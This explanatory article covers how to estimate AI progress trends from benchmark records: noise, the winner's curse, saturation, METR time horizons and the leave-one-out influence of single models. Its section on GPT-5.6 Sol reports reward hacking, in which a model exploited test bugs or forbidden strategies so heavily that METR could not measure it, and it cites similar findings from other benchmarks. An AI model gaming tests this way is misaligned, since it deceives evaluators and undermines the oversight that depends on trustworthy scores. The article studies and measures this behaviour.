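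The logistic curve can't produce the steady exponential trend by itself, although some critics also suspected that it did. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 models, explains that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the growth over time has to come from the models' results. However, it finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

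Using data from many models and years limits the effect of errors on the long-run rate, but it helps much less when measuring a recent acceleration. If horizons double every 110 days, a year contains only 3.3 doublings, so a twofold error at the end of the year, which is one doubling, is almost a third of the total. Errors common to all the long tasks would not average out either. According to the January note, Tom Cunningham of METR observed that most of those tasks lack human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. In April 2026, Lee concluded that METR's chart alone could not settle whether the latest speed-up was real. Settling that requires evidence from later models and other measures.

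### Telling the top models apart

On many ordinary benchmarks, the leaders are too close together to rank with confidence. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and compared the best model on each with the fifth best. They estimated the standard error of the gap between two success rates, s₁ and s₅, as

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

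where n_eff is an effective number of test questions. They treat the models as statistically similar if the gap is no more than 1.96 standard errors. They then calculate a saturation index, exp(−(gap/SE)²), which approaches 1 as the top scores converge. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was at least 0.7, which means that first and fifth place were less than 0.6 standard errors apart. On 14 of them it was at least 0.9, which puts the gap below a third of a standard error.

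Those counts depend heavily on n_eff, which Akhtar and colleagues set to the square root of the number of questions so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate the analysis. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 1,600-question test and the fifth best scores 86%. With all 1,600 questions, the standard error of the gap is 1.1 points, and the four-point lead is clear. With an effective 40 questions, it is 7.3 points, and the benchmark counts as highly saturated. When the team used the full number of questions instead, the benchmarks' ranking was very similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks separate models poorly than about how many do.

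Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula gives them smaller errors. Keeping test questions private made no detectable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks kept them private. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish confidence intervals and that nobody treat gains within the noise as progress.

### Remedies and their costs

Error bars on every point are the easiest improvement. METR calculates them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. Reproducing its original analysis takes around 300,000 fits, most of them for the intervals. The main drawback of error bars is that they don't move the points, so a line through the records is still too high. They also cover only the errors the analyst includes, and METR's left out the uncertainty in task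 lengths.

Repeated runs reduce the luck in individual attempts, but they add much less information than their number suggests because a model often gets the same result each time. METR launches six runs per task, about a thousand in all. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated runs had the same result throughout, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if runs were independent.

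New tasks would help more, but they are expensive. Lee reports that METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically seeks about four attempts per task, which would raise the minimum to $32,000, and each tester would need to be free for about a month. A cheaper option is to retest only the apparent winner. If the retest uses fresh tasks and the analyst reports its result without averaging in the first score, the luck that produced the record doesn't carry over. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that careful checks of this general kind showed that GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4.1's apparent gains at speeding up the training of a small language model were random noise.

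Shrinkage corrects the score directly by moving it towards the trend:

adjusted score = trend + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (score − trend)

σ is the standard deviation of the error in a score, and τ is the standard deviation of models' true scores around the trend. If the trend predicts 160, a model scores 165, and σ and τ are both 2, the adjusted score is 162.5. This is the best estimate on average if the trend, σ and τ are right. But it also halves a real leap, so an analyst who shrinks every score towards the old trend can't use the results as a fair test of whether progress has sped up.

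Pooling information across models is a milder form of shrinkage. METR's fit with a common β does this, and Nguyen and Fithian go further by estimating one shared relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Their statistical models predicted unseen tasks better than the common-β fit on every measure they tried. However, much of the gain came from older AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the approach does little for today's frontier models. Pooling also makes the method harder to follow, and in its January note METR gives ease of understanding as one reason for keeping the simple logistic curve.

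An analyst could also count a record only when the lead is larger than the error. If two models have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the new model would need a 4.2-point lead to meet the usual 95% standard. On the ECI that is three and a half months of progress, so the curve would miss many smaller but real advances. Shared errors would lower the threshold, but the analyst would first have to estimate how much of the error is shared.

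The stricter rule also makes the winner's curse worse for the models that pass. The earlier example model, which is truly 1.2 points better than its predecessor, has only an 8% chance of clearing a 4.2-point threshold. When it does, its score is about 2 points too high on average, compared with 0.5 under the ordinary record rule. The threshold is useful for deciding whether to announce a new leader, but for estimating the slope, it is better to keep the near-ties in the data and weight each score by its precision.

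## When a top score is invalid, withdrawn or soon beaten

Chance makes most records a little too high, but some top scores are wrong for reasons that error bars don't cover. The model may have cheated, or the developer may have entered a different model from the one it sells. Other records look doubtful only because a rival beat them within days, but unlike invalid scores, they are still good evidence of what AI could do at the time.

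### Records that last minutes

In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day. According to the blog post *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic's model held the record on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for 20 minutes before OpenAI's model passed it. Being beaten did not make its score less accurate. How long a record lasts depends mainly on when competitors release their next models.

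A quick successor can make a record more believable. Suppose a model scores 160 on the ECI and a rival reaches 161 three weeks later. Two companies have reached about the same level, so the first score is less likely to be a fluke. An inflated score tends to last longer. Counting only records that last at least a month would therefore remove some of the best-supported scores, keep many of the worst, and change the slope.

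A better test is whether someone else could get the same score, within the margin of error, from the same model with the same resources. An entry can fail because of how the model behaved, which version the developer submitted, what the run cost or what the model had seen in training.

### Cheating runs and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before its release in mid-2026 and got three very different time horizons. They differed because of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR (2026) reported that it detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step.

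To find such runs, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted them:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
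| Successes | over 270 hours | far beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which equals more than 16 months of progress if horizons double every 110 days. The choice of estimate also determines whether the model appears on the curve. At 11.3 hours it doesn't set a record, because METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, as The Decoder notes. At 71 or 270 hours it would hold the record by a wide margin and could keep later models off the curve for a long time.

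Discarding the doubtful runs sounds neutral, but it involves an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. At a given task length, let s be the share of runs that the model solves honestly and c the share in which it cheats. Let q be the chance that it would have solved the task in those cheating runs if cheating had been impossible. Then

true success rate = s + c × q

Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have solved none of the runs it cheated on, and counting it as success assumes it would have solved all of them. Discarding those runs assumes it would have solved them as often as the rest. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 30% of runs, fails honestly in 30% and cheats in 40%. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if those runs are discarded, because 30 of the remaining 60 in every 100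 succeed. If the model mostly cheats when it is stuck, it would have solved few of those runs honestly, and 50% is much too high. If it cheats to save effort on tasks it could have done, 30% is too low.

Discarding can also remove whole tasks. It left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The suite already had few of these, and The Decoder counts only five of its 228 tasks as 16 hours or longer. Without the missing data, METR has to extrapolate from shorter tasks, which is why the interval's upper end is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

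Counting cheating as failure is still the best default for a progress curve. It doesn't credit the model with work it didn't do, and it gives developers no reason to tolerate cheating. But undetected cheating counts as success, so the score falls as detection improves. If evaluators check new models more thoroughly than they checked old ones, the curve will understate recent progress.

The amount of cheating also depends on the test set-up. METR thinks the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks can affect it, and *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, reports results consistent with this. It analysed 526 failed runs and classed 15.4% as reward hacking, a label it applied to any run with any sign of cheating. For GPT-5.5, the share was 24% with OpenAI's Codex harness but 57% (24 of 42 failures) with another harness, Terminus. Claude Opus 4.7 had none.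 These are shares of failed runs, so they don't show how often each model cheated overall.

METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is a reasonable basis for a safety judgement, but it can't support a claim about the trend, because it partly assumes the trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a time horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was almost five months older. But GPT-5.6 Sol is only 1.4 points below the record on Epoch AI's index, so the low time horizon is weak evidence that OpenAI had fallen behind.

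Benchmark designers can build tests in which software detects cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this with text-based games, checking each action against a list of known hacks. It reports a hack rate and a separate hack-free win rate. It measures hacking over several consecutive games because models often start to hack only after some experience. The method can't catch a hack that isn't on the list.

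### Unfinished tasks and refusals

The same problem arises when a model leaves questions unanswered. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation uses it to test how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. In April 2025 the foundation tested OpenAI's newly released o3 at three levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 at high effort returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right.

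Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given o3 about 30%, and counting them as right would have given it 93%. The 82% was also misleading because o3 was more accurate on the puzzles it answered first, and weaker settings tended to fail on the ones it never answered. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. At the medium setting, o3 answered 93 of 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize scored the other seven as wrong. This gave o3 53%, and answering all 100 could have raised its score to at most 60%, a range narrow enough for many purposes. An analyst can check any incomplete result the same way, by calculating both extremes and seeing whether the model's place on the curve changes.

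Refusals by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caused similar confusion in June 2026. Safety filters blocked many questions about biology and cybersecurity, and evaluators could either count these as failures or let the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer them. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the evaluation company Vals AI got 93.18% with the substitute and 55.56% without it, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Without the substitute, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. Its overall score on Vals AI's index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

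Neither GPQA score measures what Fable 5 knows about science, because the high one includes another model's answers and the low one mostly reflects how strict the filter was. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, the evaluators separately scored the tasks that Fable 5 had completed itself. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. Discarding the other tasks did little harm, because GPT-5.5 passed almost the same share of the full set, 24.0%, so the tasks that were kept were evidently not much easier.

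### Tuned and hand-picked entries

Even when a model doesn't cheat, its developer can mislead by choosing which version to submit. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025), which ranked second. The Decoder reports that this version dropped to fifth when the site adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, and that the standard release ranked 32nd.

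Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They also said, in the same statement, which Willison reproduces, that they were publishing more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results and adding the public version to the site. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later acknowledged in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that the released model had no such tuning and ranked lower. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder. On Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, the public version has an ECI of 132 and ranked 15th of 101 models at release.

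The experimental model never reached first place, so it would not have entered a curve of overall records, but it could have distorted a curve of Meta's own models. Private testing, a less obvious form of selection, can affect any developer's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena votes and 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 launch, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. A developer could see the ratings, release the best variant and keep the other results secret. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

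This is another example of the winner's curse, this time within one company. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points. Their summary instead reports a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants. Arena replied that the size of the gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

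By the formula from the previous section, σ × m(n), the simulated gains require the variants' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 or 65 points, while Arena's estimate implies about 5. In a real test, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. If the published error ranges are 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11 points. Choosing the best of 27 identical models would then add just over 20 points, which is less than either simulation suggests but enough to change a close ranking.

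Arena objected that the gap between the identical models was within the expected noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest rating exploits that noise. Arena's point about new votes is stronger, because if the rating after release uses only those votes, it excludes the luck in the earlier ratings.

Fresh votes don't remove the effect of real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which received ratings of 1097 and 1059. Arena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model, and a version that users really prefer does deserve its higher rating, but it may be no better at anything else. In another experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%,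 with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that this test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how much a model's Arena rating would rise.

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. By September 2025, LMArena, as the site was then known, labelled scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough votes had arrived after the model's release. Under Arena's April 2026 rules, if the public can first try a model on the site itself, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version. However, developers can still test several variants privately and withdraw them without publishing the scores. Singh and colleagues had recommended a ban on hiding scores and a cap of, for example, three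 variants at a time.

### The o3 preview and its computing budget

OpenAI gave ARC Prize access to a preview of o3 four months before ARC Prize tested the public version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that the preview scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. ARC Prize now estimates that the six-attempt run cost $26 per puzzle and the 1,024-attempt run $4,560, while a person would do a puzzle for about $5. It has revised its cost estimates for the preview twice because OpenAI never published a price.

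Both scores were real, but customers couldn't get them from the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, with less computation available, and that it had been adapted for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview model on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model directly on them. Because all of this changed at once, we don't know how much of the drop came from computation alone, and we can't simply convert 87.5% into a score for ordinary users.

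The choice of which models to include changes the history that a chart shows. A curve of the best score from any tested model reaches 87.5% in December 2024 with the o3 preview, so the released o3, which scored 53% in April 2025, doesn't appear on it. A curve limited to public products does include the released o3. Both curves are correct if each is labelled with what it measures. The preview belongs on the first because it was an early demonstration of what more computation could achieve, but not on the second, because the public never had access to it.

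ARC Prize now shows cost alongside performance. Its testing policy limits each run to $10,000, which the expensive o3 run would have exceeded by a factor of about 46. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, "preview" marks an unofficial result that may be based on incomplete testing. A line on the chart connects the same model's results at different reasoning levels, so readers can see how much of a high score comes from extra effort. For its newest benchmark, ARC Prize also reports separate results for models using a minimal standard harness and models using the developer's own tools for managing long conversations.

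### Test questions in the training data

The o3 preview's training data included puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for training. Contamination, where the training data include the actual test questions or their answers, is more serious because the score may partly measure memory. A developer can cause this by accident, since training data come from the web and many benchmarks are public.

The usual check is to compare a model's score on the public questions with its score on similar questions it can't have seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports record scores only on questions it keeps off the web. It uses a semi-private set to test commercial models and reserves a fully private set for its competition. The semi-private questions pass through the developers' servers, so some could leak over time. ARC Prize therefore requires developers not to retain them and releases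 a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Under the retention rule, it declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on keeping all prompts for 30 days.

One test set may be harder than the other, so a gap between public and private scores doesn't prove contamination. When ARC Prize verifies outside submissions on ARC-AGI-1, where the public questions are easier, it therefore accepts a gap of up to 10 percentage points. The o3 preview would have passed. At the cheaper setting it scored 82.8% on the public set and 75.7% on the private one, and at the expensive setting it scored 91.5% and 87.5%.

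For ARC-AGI-2, which has two sets of nearly equal difficulty, the limit is 3 points. That is strict for a semi-private set of 120 questions. If the questions behave like random draws, an uncontaminated model with a true score of 50% has a standard error of 4.6 points on that set alone, so it would exceed the limit about half the time. At a true score of 95%, it would do so about one time in eight. Failing the check is a reason to investigate a record, but not enough reason to delete it.

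Comparing several models makes the check more informative. Suppose a suspect model scores 90% on the public questions and 70% on the private ones, while similar models average 75% and 68%. The suspect model's gap is 20 points, and the private set accounts for about 7 of them, which leaves 13 to explain. The model may have memorised public questions, but the public set might also contain more of the tasks it is good at. METR reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6's high scores on its public tasks.

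A small gap can be misleading too. If the private questions have leaked, scores on both sets rise together, so ARC Prize treats a gap that narrows over time as a warning. New questions written after the model finished training avoid this problem if they are about as hard as the old ones.

### Deleting, correcting, marking or plotting separately

Deleting a score is easiest, but it often discards useful information. Correcting the score is better when someone can rerun or rescore the test. Flagging it on the chart keeps the evidence and warns the reader, but doesn't change the fitted line. Plotting it as a separate series excludes it from the main fit while keeping it visible.

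| Type of entry | Delete | Correct | Mark | Plot separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | Loses a model that may be strong | Best option: rescore cheating as failure | Needed if the scoring rule decides the record | Can show the results of different scoring rules |
| Tuned or hand-picked version | Reasonable if nobody can test the public version | Best option: use the public version's score on fresh data | Enough while new results come in | Suits a chart of experimental models |
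| Unusually large resources | Hides a real ability | Only possible with a new run at normal cost | Always show the cost | Best option |
| Contaminated score | Right if no clean test exists | Best option: use new or private questions | Enough for an unconfirmed suspicion | Of little use, because the score isn't comparable |
| Valid but soon beaten | Never | Nothing to correct | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |

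When analysts delete or lower a record score, they also have to restore any models it had kept from counting as records. They should keep the original score in the data with the reason for the change, so that others can reverse it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they should keep the 11.3-hour figure, flag it, and check whether any conclusion changes without the model. The 71- and 270-hour figures are too unreliable to use in a fit.

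### Withdrawn models and models never released

A valid score should stay on the progress curve at its original date even if the developer later withdraws the model, whether for legal, commercial or safety reasons. The curve records what AI could do at each date, and a later withdrawal doesn't change that. If an evaluator withdraws the score itself because the test was faulty, the point must be removed. Leaderboards are different because people use them to choose a model, so it makes sense to remove one that is no longer available. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, allowed itself to do this one month after a model became unavailable.

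Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 shortly after launch and later restored it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that on 12 July 2026 the site limited the model's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards. For a progress curve, an analyst would keep the June score with its original date and treat the restored version as a new entry only if its behaviour had changed. Keeping the June score requires saved copies of the old leaderboards, since the live page shows only the revised score.

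If a developer has not released a model, a valid score for it belongs on a curve of what companies have built, but not on a curve of what the public can use. The score should come from a documented test, preferably by an outside evaluator, and be dated to when the developer announced the model or the evaluator tested it. Any later public version needs its own test and release date, as o3 did. The same rule applies to Claude Mythos Preview.

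Switching between the two kinds of curve partway through can create a false acceleration. Suppose companies' internal models are always three months ahead of their public ones, and an analyst starts including the internal models in 2026. If both improve by 14 ECI points a year, the curve would jump 3.5 points at the switch, even though neither had started improving faster.

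## How much one model changes the estimated trend

A doubtful score is worth arguing about if removing it would change the slope substantially. For a least-squares line, an exact formula gives the size of that change and shows why a modest error in one model can affect the slope more than a large error in another.

### The leave-one-out formula

Let b be the slope through all n models, and b₍ᵢ₎ the slope through all of them except model i. Then

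b − b₍ᵢ₎ = (tᵢ − t̄) × eᵢ / [S × (1 − hᵢ)]

with S = Σ(tⱼ − t̄)² and hᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / S

Here tᵢ is the model's release date and t̄ is the mean release date of all models. The residual eᵢ is the model's vertical distance from the line, positive if the model lies above it. If the result is positive, dropping the model makes the line flatter.

The further a model's release date is from the mean date (tᵢ − t̄), the more an unusual score changes the slope of the fitted line. An unusually high score raises the slope if the model was released late and lowers it if the model was released early. A model released exactly on the mean date moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, however unusual its score.

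S measures how widely the release dates are spread. If a curve covers twice as many years with releases at the same pace, S is eight times larger, and a given error in the last model changes the slope by only a quarter as much. A single model therefore affects a short, recent trend much more than a long one.

The quantity hᵢ is the model's leverage. If the model's score rises by one point, the line at that date rises by hᵢ points. The leverages in a straight-line fit always add up to 2, so with 13 models the average is 0.15. Dividing eᵢ by 1 − hᵢ corrects for the model's own effect on the line and gives its distance from the line fitted to the other models.

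The release date therefore affects a model's influence on the trend in two ways, through the length of the lever arm and through the leverage. For a given residual, the earliest and latest models have the most influence.

### The thirteen reasoning-era records

Epoch AI's September data contain 13 record models since reasoning models appeared, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Their mean release date is in early September 2025, S is 3.39 with time in years, and the slope is 14.18 ECI points a year. The table applies the formula to each model. The last column gives the slope if the analyst also adds any reasoning models that become records once that model is dropped.

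| Dropped model | Days from mean date | Points from the line | Leverage | Slope without it | Slope after rebuilding the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | −359 | −0.66 | 0.36 | 13.88 | 14.43 (o1-preview enters) |
| o1 | −263 | +1.65 | 0.23 | 14.64 | 15.25 (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet enter) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −159 | −0.43 | 0.13 | 14.12 | 14.12 |
| o3 | −143 | +1.38 | 0.12 | 14.36 | 14.26 (o4-mini enters) |
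| o3-pro | −88 | −0.31 | 0.09 | 14.16 | 14.16 |
| GPT-5 | −30 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 14.18 | 14.18 |
| GPT-5 Pro | +31 | −2.15 | 0.08 | 14.24 | 14.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +73 | −1.01 | 0.09 | 14.25 | 14.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | +96 | +0.11 | 0.10 | 14.17 | 14.05 (GPT-5.2 enters) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | +152 | −0.92 | 0.13 | 14.31 | 14.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | +180 | +0.32 | 0.15 | 14.13 | 13.88 (GPT-5.4 enters) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | +229 | +1.58 | 0.19 | 13.82 | 13.62 (GPT-5.5 enters) |
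| Claude Fable 5 | +276 | +0.53 | 0.25 | 14.03 | 14.03 |

For example, o1 came out 0.72 years before the mean date and scored 1.65 points above the line, and its 1 − h is 0.77. Including it changes the slope by −0.72 × 1.65 / (3.39 × 0.77), or about −0.45, so the slope rises to 14.64 without it. The slope rises because removing a strong early model lowers the early part of the line.

GPT-5 Pro is the biggest outlier of the 13 models, more than two points below the line, but dropping it changes the slope by only 0.06. Dropping o1-mini, which is much closer to the line, changes the slope by 0.30. An analyst who looked only for points far from the line would probably focus on GPT-5 Pro and overlook o1-mini's larger effect on the slope.

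No single reasoning-era record is responsible for the apparent acceleration. Without rebuilding, removing any one model leaves the slope between 13.8 and 14.6. The largest shift is 0.45, less than the slope's ordinary standard error of about 0.63. With rebuilding, the slope ranges from 13.6 to 15.3, but even the lowest value is more than twice the slope of about 6.4 for non-reasoning models.

Leave-one-out checks can still understate the influence of a group. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are both late and above the line, so when one is removed, the other still keeps the slope high. Dropping both lowers the slope to 13.4, a bigger change than the sum of the changes from dropping each alone. If the analyst then rebuilds the curve, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 enter it, and the slope is 12.9. This matters when several scores could share the same fault, for example because one company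 ran all its models with the same unusually large budget.

### The older line depends on GPT-4

The non-reasoning line is much more sensitive to a single model. GPT-4 came out almost a year before the next of the line's ten record models, and its leverage is 0.68, over a third of the line's total.

Dropping GPT-4 would raise the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. Rebuilding the curve with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored about four points lower than the original, would also add the first GPT-4 Turbo and give a slope of 9.5. With this replacement, the reasoning-era slope would be 1.5 times the non-reasoning slope instead of 2.2 times.

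The size of the acceleration depends heavily on how accurately Epoch has scored one old model, GPT-4. With the list of records held fixed, each point added to GPT-4's score lowers the non-reasoning slope by 0.44 points a year, and the score's 90% interval is more than nine points wide. An extra point for Fable 5 would raise the newer slope by half as much. GPT-4 was a real advance, so this sensitivity is not a reason to remove it.

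The leave-one-out test shows that the estimate of the faster recent pace hardly depends on any one model, while the estimate of the slower pace before it depends mostly on GPT-4.

### Why a deletion means rebuilding the curve

The formula assumes that removing one model leaves the others on the curve unchanged. This is often false for a progress curve, because which other models qualify depends on the one removed. In six of the 13 cases above, dropping a record adds at least one other model to the curve.

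o1-mini shows how misleading a simple deletion can be. Without it, the slope falls to 13.88, which suggests that o1-mini was making progress look faster. But o1-preview came out on the same day and scored slightly lower. Once it takes o1-mini's place, the slope rises to 14.43, so the effect goes in the opposite direction.

The problem is worse when the suspect score is far too high. Suppose we add an invented model to the 13 records, released on 7 April 2026 with a score of 165.3. That score is 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro, released 16 days later with 161.7, and Fable 5, released in June with 162.5, then no longer count as records because neither beats the invented model.

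| What the analyst does | Records in the fit | Slope, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the invented model out from the start | 13 | 14.2 |
| Includes it, so that it masks two real records | 12 | 15.0 |
| Includes it, then deletes it without rebuilding | 11 | 13.4 |
| Deletes it and restores the two masked records | 13 | 14.2 |

Deleting the bad data point without rebuilding the series replaces an overestimate of 0.8 points a year with an underestimate of 0.7. The second error is harder to spot because the remaining 11 data points are all genuine and lie close to a straight line, but they stop in March 2026 and leave out the strongest models of the spring.

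Masking can also change the slope when the outlier has almost no leverage. This would happen if the invented model appeared on 6 September 2025 instead, very close to the mean date, and was again 5.8 points too high. If all the real records stayed in the fit, the slope would not change. But the invented model's score of 157 masks the next four records, from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.3 Codex, and the slope rises to 14.7. Removing the invented model from that curve with the leave-one-out formula gives a slope of 14.6. Correcting the other 0.4 points of error requires restoring the four masked models to the fit.

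The practical rule is to delete the suspected outlier from the full list of models, not from the list of records, and then pick the records again. With about 230 models, a computer can do this almost instantly.

The set of record-setting models can change even if no model is removed from the data. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it led the index with 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. In Epoch AI's analysis of how long each model had led, which runs through June, Fable 5 has 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3, so Fable 5 never sets a record. By late July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, GPT-5.6 Sol was in front. In the September data, Fable 5 leads again and Sol isn't a record. Gaps this small can easily reverse when Epoch refits the index. Leaving Fable 5 out moves the slope only from 14.2 to 14.0, but a claim about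 which model leads may not hold after the next update.

### Requiring a minimum time at the top

One possible filter is to exclude records that were beaten within a month. Three of the 13 were: Gemini 2.5 Pro after 16 days, Gemini 3 Pro after 23 and GPT-5.3 Codex after 28. Removing all three raises the slope from 14.18 to 14.33, about 1%, and no other model becomes a record in their place. The effect is small because each was within about a point of the trend line and they were spread across the period.

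Raising the minimum time in the lead to 50 days removes three more records, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. The slope through the remaining seven is 14.16, almost the same as the original. But rebuilding the curve without the three Pro models adds the standard GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which would have led for only 49 and 47 days. Removing those two adds Claude Opus 4.7, which also falls short. The analyst has to decide whether to apply the rule once or repeat it until every record passes, and neither choice is obviously right.

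The test also doesn't work on the newest record, often the one in dispute, until enough time has passed. Inflated scores tend to pass it. The invented April model would still have been in first place after 147 days, when Epoch took its data on 1 September, and would have passed either version of the test more easily than any real record on the curve.

As a check on whether a cluster of quick releases is driving the result, the calculation is still useful, and here it is reassuring.

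### METR's revision of its time horizons

In January 2026, METR changed many scores at once. METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and updated another 53, and switched to different software for running the models. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, but the changes formed a pattern that tilted the line:

| Model | Old time horizon | New time horizon | Change |
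|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The early models went down and the late ones went up, and both changes make the line steeper. The percentages understate the early changes because the fit uses a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a 35% fall is about as large as a 55% rise, at 0.63 doublings each. The 57% fall is 1.24 doublings, by far the largest change in the table.

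The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but 20% is roughly how much the doubling time fell. The number of doublings per year rose 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. The first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are near the two ends of the trend line, account for only about half of that increase, since a line through just those two models would have become 13% steeper. The rest comes from the models in between and from the change in which models METR included.

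METR changed the tasks, the software and the list of models together, so its revision does not isolate the influence of one model. To compare the old and new software directly, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, but METR concluded that the software explained only a small share of the changes in time horizons. It attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

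The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it looks, because the old interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same.

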